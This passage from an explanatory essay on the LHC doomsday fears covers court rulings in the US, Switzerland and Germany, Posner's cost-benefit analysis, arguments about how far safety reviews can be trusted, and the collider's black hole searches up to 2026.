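Wagner appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Three judges heard the case in Honolulu in June 2010, when the LHC had been colliding protons at 7 TeV for nearly three months. They upheld the dismissal on 24 August in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* reprinted the ruling and called it "short and sweet".

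The appeal judges ruled on a different ground from Gillmor's, standing, which is a plaintiff's right to be heard by a court. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered or be facing an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling in the plaintiff's favour is likely to put right. If the injury lies in the future, there must be a "credible threat of harm".

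Wagner failed every part of the test. The judges said that at most he had alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear was not an injury. Even if it had been, the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement would not have caused the end of the world. A ruling against the government would not have protected anyone either, because CERN controlled the collider and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

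According to Mank (2010), the Ninth Circuit had long been more generous than the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to plaintiffs who, like Wagner, complained that the government had skipped a required procedure. Mank expected the Supreme Court's stricter 2009 decision in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* to change this. The judges did not cite that decision in rejecting Wagner's appeal, which would probably have failed anyway because the second and third problems were so plain.

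By asking for a credible threat, the court touched on whether the danger was plausible. But it settled the point in two sentences, without mentioning black holes, white dwarfs or any of CERN's safety reports. It also marked the ruling as not for publication, so it does not bind judges in later cases. Neither court adopted the government's argument that a harm to everybody is not personal to anyone. If courts did accept that argument, no one could sue over the worst harms.

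Wagner might have done better to concentrate on CERN. Johnson argued that CERN's immunity did not extend to the United States and that its work there gave American courts jurisdiction over it. For example, CERN relied on a worldwide network of computers to process the LHC's data. American sites were to handle about a quarter of it, and Fermilab half of that. By Johnson's argument, a plaintiff could have sued CERN in Illinois, where Fermilab is. No court has tested this, and an American judge who ruled against CERN would still have needed a way to enforce the order in Geneva.

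### Zurich and Strasbourg

In June 2008 a German woman living in Zurich, identified in the case names as Schröter, sued CERN directly in the city's district court, in what she called an action over the "endangerment of my life". The court dismissed the case because CERN has immunity in Switzerland. Unless CERN waived that immunity, the court would have had to dismiss the claim even if the evidence of danger had been overwhelming, so the dismissal is not evidence about whether black holes were a danger. Ordinary companies have no such immunity, so campaigners suing AI companies in 2026 did not face this obstacle.

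CERN's duty to settle disputes by other means did little to help the objectors. Its agreement with Switzerland leaves the method open, and its agreement with France calls for arbitration in cases that do not involve contracts. Johnson found no sign that any objector had demanded arbitration. He thought arbitration might have been pointless, because CERN would have controlled its form.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states, and CERN is not a state, so critics of the LHC, including Otto Rössler, filed their complaint against governments that belonged to CERN. They argued that the experiment threatened the right to life. The case is named *Goritschnig v. Österreich*, after an Austrian applicant and the Austrian government. With the first beam due on 10 September, the critics asked for interim measures, which are emergency orders that apply while the court considers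 a case.

The court refused in a short email that gave no reasons. Accounts differ on the date, but the copy of the email that Johnson obtained is dated 29 August 2008. The refusal covered only the emergency order. Physics Today's *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (2008) reported on 3 September that the courts in Europe and the United States would consider the claims further but would not delay the start-up. Physics World reported in early 2010 that no court had yet decided any of the cases on its merits.

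### Suing Germany instead of CERN

Schröter had meanwhile found a way around CERN's immunity. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects the right to life, and German courts have long held that this obliges the state to shield people from dangers created by others. She therefore asked the administrative court in Cologne to make the German government use the country's CERN membership to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. Like Rössler, she feared that the Earth might have about five years left.

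The Cologne court ruled against Schröter on 8 September 2008, two days before the first beam, and the higher administrative court in Münster did the same that autumn. The judges thought the danger was not probable enough to rule in her favour. They also found that the government had investigated the risk properly, with no sign that it had ignored a relevant scenario. Schröter then filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

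That court's decision, Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), is the most thorough legal treatment the LHC fears received. It is dated 18 February 2010, and the press reported it on 9 March. The court considered Schröter's complaint without waiting for the lower courts to finish with her case. It reasoned that the LHC would probably reach the energies she feared before they finished, and that if her fears were correct, she would lose her rights permanently. But it found her complaint inadmissible because she had not shown that the government could have violated her right to life.

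The judges began with a principle that favoured her. The greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. They said that scientists must be able to rule out a disaster of "apocalyptic" size for practical purposes. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way such a disaster could happen, or at least cannot fully rule one out, the state has to take precautions, and if it is taking part in the dangerous activity itself, it has to stop.

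This sounds like a standard that could halt a great deal of research. The court limited it by saying that the constitution does not protect people from every risk they can imagine, and that everyone in a technological society has to live with some uncertainty that lies beyond present knowledge. It then set out what a person who warns of a catastrophe has to provide:

- The warning must describe a coherent way for the harm to come about. Demanding that the state disprove the danger is not enough.
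- It must deal with the arguments against it, at an adequate technical level. A general distrust of the laws of physics does not count.
- Any supporting ideas must be consistent with well-tested knowledge in the field.
- Other people must be able to check the proposed chain of events independently. Otherwise anyone could block any project by inventing a disaster to suit it.

Schröter had relied on a theorem that the court considered irrelevant to the LHC's safety, and on ideas such as an "atto-quasar" that, by her own account, no one had published or even outlined. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse these gaps. It contrasted her case, in which the existence of the hazard was in dispute, with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everybody agreed that radioactive material was deadly but disagreed about whether engineers could contain it.

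This test depends almost entirely on whether the warning is coherent. If a coherent warning predicts the end of the world, the state must act even when the probability is very small. Rainer Plaga's paper would have come closer to passing than Schröter's complaint did, because it offered calculations based on a published model and addressed the opposing study in detail. But Plaga did not sue, and the weakness in that model would have given the government a strong reply.

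### How much the German courts checked

The Constitutional Court said that judges cannot decide a scientific controversy and that weighing the competing views was the government's job. A court should check that the government had done this responsibly, so the judges did not examine the physics. In the papers the court had seen, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their ideas, while most of those who had studied the question thought those ideas had been refuted.

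Reports in English made the court sound slightly more certain than it was. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a story from the news agency AFP, quoted the court as referring to "overwhelming scientific opinion", but the German phrase means "prevailing" opinion.

Schröter had objected that the government adopted the prevailing view without checking it. The judges rejected this, saying that the government may rely on knowledge that scientists regard as well established. That is reasonable, since ministers can't redo the calculations. But the court relied on the government, the government relied on scientific opinion, and scientific opinion about black holes relied heavily on two reviews that CERN had commissioned and a study co-written by a CERN physicist. The ruling is therefore good evidence that Schröter's case was poor, but adds very little to the evidence that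 the LHC was safe.

It also depended on expert opinion in one field. A court applying the same test to AI would have to ask what AI researchers believe and how they argue for it, and physicists' confidence in the LHC would not help answer that.

The Constitutional Court had dealt only with the urgent case, so the full case continued in Cologne. The hearing took place on 27 January 2011, according to *Rossler-Cook versus Hawking and the CERN Detectors*, a Lifeboat Foundation blog post by critics of the collider. It lasted three hours, and Rössler debated two scientists who spoke for CERN. This was the closest any court came to hearing the two sides argue about the science.

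The critics highly valued a remark by the presiding judge, Hans-Martin Niemeier. As quoted in a campaigners' press release on OpEdNews, he gave the court's opinion that "it should be possible" to discuss the two safety reports at a government conference on the collider's risks. This was a suggestion, not an order, but the release announced that a German court had "called for" the government to hold such a conference. The blog post went further and said that the court had asked "CERN and the world" for one. The court found against Schröter, and she appealed.

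The higher court in Münster rejected her appeal in October 2012, when the LHC had been running for more than two years. In *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), AFP quoted the judges as saying of CERN's own 2003 and 2008 safety reports, "Objectively, there is no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". They added that she had presented no conclusive evidence.

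This ruling came closest to finding the LHC safe, although it put the burden on Schröter to show that the reports were wrong. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quoted a stronger statement, that a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science. But the article attributed the statement to the regional justice ministry and relied on a Google translation, so it is a poor guide to what the judges decided.

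### Why judges rarely forbid an uncertain harm

Even if an American court had accepted jurisdiction over CERN, the plaintiffs would still have needed an injunction, a court order forbidding someone to do something. Courts readily grant injunctions when someone threatens to break the law, but no law prohibited switching on a collider. Johnson imagined a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" with binding rules, and said an injunction would have been easy to get if CERN had broken one. Without such rules, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that running the LHC was negligent.

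American courts seldom forbid negligence in advance, and Johnson gave two main reasons. The first is that judges are better at settling what the law is than at predicting events. When homeowners sue to stop an airport from opening at night, everybody knows there will be more noise, and the court only has to decide whether the homeowners have a right to quiet. In a case about future negligence, nobody knows whether anyone will be injured. The second reason is that there is no claim for negligence until someone is hurt, even if a person drives carelessly all day.

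The second reason is that people rarely need such an order. Someone whose neighbour gets drunk and fires guns in the front garden can call the police. Someone worried about dangerous drivers does not know which one to sue and will do better to campaign for stricter traffic laws. Regulation usually deals with a danger before anyone goes to court. The LHC was unusual because it had a single known operator and no outside regulator responsible for deciding whether its collisions might destroy the planet.

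Courts do make exceptions. One ordered a telephone company to protect an employee from her colleagues' tobacco smoke. In New York in 1892, a judge refused to stop a builder from blasting rock next to a property that earlier blasts had damaged, but invited the property's owner to come back with better evidence.

The exception most useful to the LHC's opponents was *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1946. A coal company in the mountains of eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up the roof of its mine. The railway company feared that the mountainside would slide onto its tracks below and sued to stop the work. About as many experts supported the railway as the mine. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that the coal company could pay for any damage to the tracks and that a slide would kill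 people only if a train happened to be passing.

The appeal court reversed the decision. It accepted that a fatal accident was unlikely and that few trains used the line, but said that no payment could make up for a death. The judges wrote that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Johnson thought these words fitted the LHC especially well. Taken literally, though, they would forbid almost everything, including the railway, since trains sometimes kill people. The facts of the case suggest a narrower rule. Everybody knew that removing the support from under a mountain can cause landslides, and even the trial judge had found some slipping probable. The uncertainty was about when a slide would come and whether it would hit anyone, whereas the LHC dispute was about whether the hazard existed at all. The German Constitutional Court made the same distinction when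 it separated Schröter's case from the ones about nuclear power.

A plaintiff might have had a better chance of getting a temporary injunction, which stops an activity until there can be a full trial. US courts have used several tests for this. Under one fairly generous test, the plaintiff has to raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the injunction would cause much greater hardship than granting it. Stopping the LHC would have delayed one of the most expensive experiments in history, perhaps for years. That would have been a serious hardship, but a trivial one compared with the loss of the Earth. The dispute would therefore have been about whether the objectors' physics raised a serious question, and no American court ever reached that issue.

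## 2004 to 2017: how far a safety review can be trusted

A judge who did reach that issue could not have checked the physics. Between 2004 and 2017, several writers who had followed the collider disputes proposed general methods for judging a risk that outsiders cannot calculate themselves.

### Posner puts a price on the planet

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, used cost-benefit analysis in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book dealt mainly with asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and the danger of strangelets from RHIC. It also mentioned superintelligent machines, but according to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), Posner set them aside because they would need decades of scientific progress.

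For RHIC, Posner took the benefits of ten years of research and subtracted the cost of the machine and the expected loss from a disaster. He discounted future sums, so that a dollar in ten years counted for less than a dollar now. These were his figures:

- The research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in all.
- Building and running the collider cost $1.7 billion.
- The chance of a disaster was 1 in 10 million a year, or one in a million over ten years.
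- Human extinction would cost $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. Posner valued each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations.

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$100 million

On these figures, RHIC was probably not worth the risk. But Posner admitted he had "plucked" the $250 million out of the air, and he thought it far too generous. His probability fell between the upper limits in the CERN and Brookhaven studies, so it was not an estimate of the risk.

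Posner valued a life at $50,000. Economists who study how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work usually value one at several million dollars. Posner cut this by a factor of about a hundred because he thought people care disproportionately less about risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. Johnson objected that a person who dies in an unlikely accident is just as dead as one who dies in a likely one. A higher value would have strengthened Posner's conclusion against the collider.

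Both critics showed how easily the answer changes. The table keeps the cost of the machine at $1.7 billion and varies the rest. Johnson suggested the figures in the second row, and Parson suggested those in the third. The last row values a life at $5 million, which is closer to what economists normally assume.

| Assumptions | Benefits | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's own | $2.1 billion | $500 million | −$100 million |
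| Benefits of $350 million a year, $35,000 a life | $3.0 billion | $180 million | +$1.1 billion |
| CERN's limit on the risk, 1 in 500 million a year | $2.1 billion | $10 million | +$390 million |
| $5 million a life | $2.1 billion | $50 billion | −$49.6 billion |

The method works better for asteroids than for colliders, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from old craters and from the objects they track, while there is no comparable record of collider disasters. Posner divided the $4 million or so that governments spent each year on the asteroid problem by the cost of an impact that killed 1.5 billion people. The spending made sense only if the chance of such an impact was about 1 in 800 million a year, but the scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000. Even if Posner had overestimated the value of a life by a factor of a hundred, he would still have concluded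 that governments should do more.

Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist whom Hemel quoted in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, said that weighing risks against benefits is useful only if the risk is not zero, and that the risk of a strangelet disaster was close enough to zero. If he is right, Posner's calculation is pointless, but an outsider cannot check whether he is.

Parson thought the calculation was useful because it made people ask what society gains from a collider, but he doubted that anyone would make a decision based on it. People who disagree about running RHIC may really disagree about how much danger humanity should accept to learn how nature works, and estimates of spin-off inventions can't settle that disagreement.

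### What survival can and cannot show

Posner's probability came from studies that relied on the survival of the Moon and the stars. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Suppose vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be gone, but anyone still alive would be on one of the rare exceptions and would look back on billions of years without a disaster. Because of this observer selection effect, the Earth's long survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare.

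One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's black hole study also qualify, since people on Earth would probably have survived their destruction.

Vacuum decay is harder to rule out in this way. A bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see one coming or observe a region it had destroyed. The cosmic-ray argument had seemed strongest against vacuum decay, but the selection effect weakens it most in this case.

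Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation:

1. Astronomers can estimate how many habitable planets formed at each stage of the universe's history.
2. If disasters destroy regions of space at a steady rate, the chance that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before a disaster.
3. If τ is short, few regions last long enough for a planet to form late, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early.
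4. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late.

If such disasters happened on average every 1.1 billion years or more often, there would be at most one chance in a thousand of finding ourselves on a planet as young as Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters happen no more than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven committee had estimated in its report that nature triggers these events at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore divided their rate by a thousand, which put the risk from accelerators at no more than about one in a trillion a year.

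Adrian Kent, who had criticised the RHIC reviews, replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the argument contained a fundamental error. If a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it forms, he argued, its formation date is no evidence of how common disasters are. The argument would work only for disasters that can also prevent a planet from forming. An asteroid that passes through a region billions of years before a planet forms there, for example, does not stop the planet from forming.

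The objection holds for most kinds of disaster, but not for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not its planets had formed. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft of their paper. In the longer version, they use Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay and rely on other planets and stars for the other disasters.

Kent also challenged the factor of a thousand. Under the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions, the factor was only ten, so the limit should be 10⁻¹⁰ a year. With six billion people alive, that is 0.6 expected deaths a year instead of 0.006. He did not find even the smaller figure reassuring, because it left out future generations.

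None of this helps with dangers that have no natural equivalent. Tegmark and Bostrom said their limit did not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or an engineered microbe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published this correction to its safety case. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took the delay as a sign of a wider problem. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, wrote Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, they really give the chance of a disaster if their argument is sound. To get the full probability, one has to add the chance of a disaster if it is not:

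P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the safety argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety review can give only P(X | A).

Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The flaw then adds

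1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The true risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the review's figure. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss rises from 8 deaths to about 8,000.

If a flawed argument meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw would add one in a billion to the risk. The total would be two in a billion, and the expected loss would be 16 deaths. The risk would be 500 times smaller than before, although the review would be just as likely to be wrong.

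The result therefore depends heavily on how plausible the danger was to begin with. A teapot is very unlikely to explode even if the proof that it can't contains a mistake, but a mistake in proving that a new kind of bomb will stay within its predicted size may kill people.

US scientists made that second mistake with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954. They expected it to release the energy of four to eight million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because their model had left out a reaction in lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues classed this as a failure of the model, one of three kinds of failure they distinguished. A theory can also be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. A calculation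 can be wrong too, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

It is hard to say how often safety arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They conceded that physics might have a lower error rate, but they counted about 30 steps in the CERN physicists' 1999 argument from exploding stars. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. That is far more than the risk the physicists reported, two in a billion a year.

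The same problem affects a number that Michelangelo Mangano gave in a talk at the institute in 2008. According to Johnson, Mangano said that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a suitable white dwarf would still exist was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The figure may be correct, but it assumes that he and Giddings had correctly worked out how black holes stop and grow inside a star. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they had not, the 10⁻⁴⁰ hardly matters, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

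A second argument can reduce the problem if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing will both fail only one time in a million. But if both rely on a theory that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, they will fail together at least that often. Ord and colleagues praised the black hole study for making three arguments, about decay, electric charge and white dwarfs, with each later one covering the case where the one before it fails.

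They still thought that CERN had not done enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and 6.5 billion people were alive, then the part of the risk that comes from flawed arguments had to be below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues considered it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument.

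Assuming that disaster would be very unlikely even if the safety case had a flaw was less bold than Ord and colleagues suggested. Most errors in the safety case would leave the rest of it intact. If astronomers had misjudged the white dwarfs, for example, a black hole would still need extra dimensions to form, and physicists would still expect it to decay. The chance of disaster given a flaw was therefore probably very small, as long as nobody counts the same evidence both in the safety argument and in the chance of disaster if that argument fails. But CERN had not tried to estimate that chance. Ord and colleagues wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to do so, and correctly expected the collider to start without an estimate.

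One objection to their method is that uncertainty could just as well make the true risk lower. They answered that when a review gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. But the correction matters much less when the stated risk is large, as with the probabilities some AI researchers give for human extinction. It might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

Another reply is that their own paper might be wrong. They accepted this, and supposed a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reviews at face value after all. In the first example above, the combined estimate would then be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the review's figure.

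### Johnson's four questions

The formula requires some idea of how likely a safety argument is to fail. Johnson thought a judge could form one by looking at the people behind the argument. The usual tests for expert evidence in US courts would not help much. One is whether the expert's theory can be tested, but testing the objectors' theory means running the collider. Another is whether other scientists generally accept the theory, but those scientists are the people accused of misjudging the danger.

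After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigation blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the shuttle. Johnson argued that a court could ask about such weaknesses before an accident. He proposed four questions:

1. Is the theory behind the safety argument new or still changing?
2. Could the scientists have made mistakes in their data, calculations or assumptions?
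3. Could habits of mind or pressure from colleagues keep people from noticing a danger or speaking about it?
4. Do the reviewers have an interest in a particular answer?

Johnson thought CERN did badly on all of them. John Ellis of LSAG had himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". The 1999 assurance that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole had lasted only two years, and Johnson wondered whether the argument from white dwarfs would hold up any better.

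As a possible source of error, Johnson noted that Giddings and Mangano had cited only one paper, from 2007, for five of the eight white dwarfs. The astronomers who observed these stars did not know that the safety of the Earth would depend on their measurements, and might have taken more care if they had. His later article gave a more telling example. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units, which Fermilab had built, burst during a test. Fermilab's director said his staff were "dumbfounded" that they had missed a simple balance of forces, and that four engineering reviews had missed it too. Johnson did not claim that this made black holes more likely, but it does show that several rounds of expert review can miss an elementary mistake.

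Johnson used a search for free quarks, which should carry a fraction of an electron's charge, to show how habits of mind can distort even mathematics. The researchers' results at first agreed well with the expected fractions. The agreement disappeared when they repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data, which they removed only at the end so that they could not know which answer they were heading for.

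His evidence of pressure at CERN was weaker. During his talk in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who thought that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand. Laughing and holding a laser pointer, he added, "Don't forget, I got this laser here." Johnson took this to mean that dissent was unwelcome, but it may have been only a joke. More significantly, when Francesco Calogero published his criticism of the RHIC reviews, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views.

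### The collider that Congress cancelled

Particle physicists had a special reason to stick together. In the early 1990s the United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider near Waxahachie, Texas. It was to collide protons at 40 TeV, nearly three times the LHC's design energy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after spending $2 billion. Scientists who had moved to Texas lost their jobs, and universities cut hiring in the field. A decade later, one physicist said graduate students were still "staying away in droves".

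Supporters of the project partly blamed other physicists. There had been rivalry with Fermilab, and some scientists in other branches of physics had spoken against the collider in the hope that their own fields would get the money, which they did not. Johnson thought that the survivors had learned to present a united front. CERN's physicists also felt exposed because the LHC took up most of the laboratory's budget. In his 2008 talk at Oxford, Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

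This helps to explain why a physicist with doubts might have kept quiet. Johnson reasoned that a physicist who warned of a disaster that never came would look foolish. If the warning stopped the collider, the physicist could never prove it had been right, and colleagues would blame them for ruining the field's best opportunity in a generation. If the physicist said nothing and the disaster happened, everyone would soon be dead, so the physicist's reputation would not matter. The reasoning is sound, but Johnson did not identify anyone at CERN who had privately believed the LHC was dangerous.

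His fourth question, about the reviewers' interests, was the hardest for CERN to answer. He wrote that there would be an enormous scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel of its own employees. He also pointed out that the black hole study's conclusion, "no risk of any significance", is partly a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, and people whose careers depend on an experiment may accept more risk than everyone else.

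Johnson thought his questions raised enough doubt for a court to examine the case seriously. He did not say that a judge should stop the LHC, and he thought the chance of disaster was "quite slim". A reader can use the questions to judge how much reassurance to take from a safety review, but not to determine whether the danger is real. Reviewers with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and nearly every large laboratory would do badly on the question about interests. The objectors also had reputations at stake. Calogero proposed appointing one team to assess the danger as objectively as possible and another to argue that the experiment was unsafe, and Ord and colleagues recommended the same.

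### Keeping numbers out of it

Another difficulty, Johnson wrote in his 2017 article on judicial review, is that a full assessment of a new experiment may need the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to provide. How fast a stable black hole would grow depends on how many dimensions space has, which physicists hoped the LHC would help them find out.

He also argued that CERN had deliberately stopped talking about probabilities. In 2007 its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the New Yorker that CERN's officials were under instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. After Ellis's talk the next year, an audience member said he had "very wisely" avoided the word "probability". "Absolutely," Ellis replied. Ellis added that he had obtained a statement from Martin Rees, whose book had made the 1 in 50 million figure famous, saying that Rees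 had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

CERN had a fair reason not to give a figure for the risk, because people had repeatedly mistaken upper limits on the risk at RHIC for estimates of it. But Johnson pointed out that giving no figure also suited the laboratory, since any number above zero, multiplied by the Earth's population, could make the experiment seem not to be worth the risk. Physicists gave no figure for the benefits either. They readily conceded that particle physics brings no financial return, and Posner had noticed that this "stumps" anyone who wants to argue that the costs exceed the benefits.

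Since numbers were missing or unreliable, Johnson advised courts to reason in words. They should trust a short, simple argument more than a long one, because each extra assumption is another chance for bias. They should also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about uncertainty elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent", but when writing about the financial crisis she warned that experts can be short-sighted, have conflicts of interest and ignore unlikely events that could do great harm.

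Randall admitted that she did not quite know how to reconcile the two positions. A partial answer is that physicists have tested their theories far more severely than economists have tested theirs. That justifies trusting physicists more within the range of their experiments, but the LHC was built to go beyond that range.

### Anyone can invent a catastrophe

Defenders of the collider had a strong reply to all of this. Anyone can quickly imagine a way for the world to end, but experts may have to work for weeks to rule it out. In 2008 a science blogger, Alan Gillis, suggested that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets might explode like a small supernova and destroy part of Switzerland and France. He based the idea on a real effect, called a bosenova, that physicists had seen in a cloud of ultracold rubidium. Two theorists at CERN wrote a paper explaining that helium is too different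 from rubidium for this to happen, but Gillis could then have proposed another danger for them to rule out.

Expected-loss calculations make the problem worse. Johnson tried valuing every year of human life until the Sun destroys the Earth, at $129,000 a year for each of six billion people. The total was about $3.9 × 10²⁴. An experiment worth a billion dollars would then be justified only if the chance of disaster were below about 1 in 4,000 trillion. No safety review could establish that, since the chance of a mistake in the review would always be greater. If critics are allowed to invent both the catastrophe and its probability, they can stop any experiment. Johnson, who wanted courts to hear such cases, warned that "frivolous objectors" could then control the courts.

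Physicists made the same point with jokes. Nima Arkani-Hamed had said that the LHC might make dragons, and Engelen told the New Yorker that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table. Johnson called this a straw man, because the LHC's critics were relying on published theories in which the collider would make black holes, not on the general rule that anything is possible. He was right about the critics, but the jokes show that a probability above zero is not in itself a reason to stop anything.

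Ord and colleagues also considered the objection, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. But without any plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two expected losses cancel out. The same goes for many vague fears about research. Stephen Hawking, for example, said that the LHC was "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out", which makes extinction an equally speculative result of not running it.

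A claim of danger therefore needs a coherent mechanism, which gives people a reason to think that acting is riskier than not acting. Germany's Constitutional Court had asked for much the same thing. This test sorts the collider fears fairly well without an invented probability. The black hole scenario passed because it came from published physics, which justified a detailed investigation but not a ban on the experiment. The fear of exploding helium barely passed, and a short paper was enough to answer it.

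Requiring critics to supply a mechanism still lets in some weak claims, because a skilled theorist can usually build one that is coherent but very unlikely, and physicists may tire of answering. The requirement can also exclude real dangers. Before the Castle Bravo test, a critic who said only that the bomb might be much more powerful than predicted would not have met it, since even the bomb's designers had not thought of the mechanism that mattered.

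## 2009 to 2026: what running the collider has and has not shown

The LHC did have a serious accident, but it was an ordinary engineering failure. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam, engineers were raising the current in a row of magnets, with no protons in the machine. A faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, and the resulting electrical arc burned through a container of liquid helium. About six tonnes of helium escaped and expanded too fast for the relief valves to release, because the designers had sized them for a smaller leak. The pressure pushed heavy magnets off their supports. Nobody was hurt, but CERN had to remove 53 magnets, and the first collisions came more than a year late.

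The safety reviews covered only what collisions might create, so the accident is not evidence for or against their conclusions. Both the accident and the bursting of a magnet unit in 2007 show that the project's engineers could miss a serious weakness.

The LHC first collided protons in November 2009, at 0.9 TeV. It reached 2.36 TeV that December, 7 TeV in March 2010, 8 TeV in 2012, 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. Because of the accident and the repairs, CERN raised the energy in steps no larger than threefold, which was close to the gradual start Rainer Plaga had asked for. CERN switched the machine off on 29 June 2026 and later announced the next step in *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*. As of December 2026, the collider is off while teams replace 1.2 kilometres of it. The upgraded version should produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design.

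### The search for black holes

Physicists have looked for micro black holes throughout the LHC's life because finding one would have been a great discovery. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, examined about 10¹⁶ collisions recorded at 13 TeV from 2016 to 2018. An evaporating black hole should throw out many energetic particles in all directions, whereas ordinary violent collisions mostly produce a few jets, or narrow sprays of particles. The collaboration added up the sideways momentum of everything that came out of each collision, used the simpler events to predict how many crowded ones to expect, and found no significant excess. Using a second method, a program trained to recognise events shaped like an exploding black hole, it excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the theory, with 95 per cent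 confidence.

In September 2026 the ATLAS Collaboration reported on a different kind of black hole in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*. A "quantum" black hole would have only one to three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, and would break into two particles instead of many. ATLAS looked for an electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) flying opposite a jet in collisions from 2022 to 2024. The small increase in collision energy, from 13 to 13.6 TeV, should have made the heaviest of these black holes about ten times as common.

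For pairs with a combined mass above 5 TeV, known processes should have produced about 1.5 events with an electron and 3.1 with a muon. ATLAS found one with an electron and three with a muon. None was above 5.5 TeV, whereas black holes would have appeared mainly above 6 TeV. The result excludes quantum black holes lighter than 8.6 to 9.4 TeV in theories with two to six large extra dimensions, and lighter than 7.2 TeV in a theory with one warped dimension.

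These results count heavily against the 2001 prediction that the LHC might make a black hole every second. ATLAS also covered the range of masses that Giddings and Mangano had left out of their study and that had worried Plaga. But both searches looked for black holes that decay, and a dangerous one would be stable. A stable, neutral black hole would leave no spray of particles and might leave no trace at all. CMS did include a model in which a black hole radiates for a while and then leaves a stable remnant. Its limits were weaker for that model because the remnant carries off energy the detector cannot measure.

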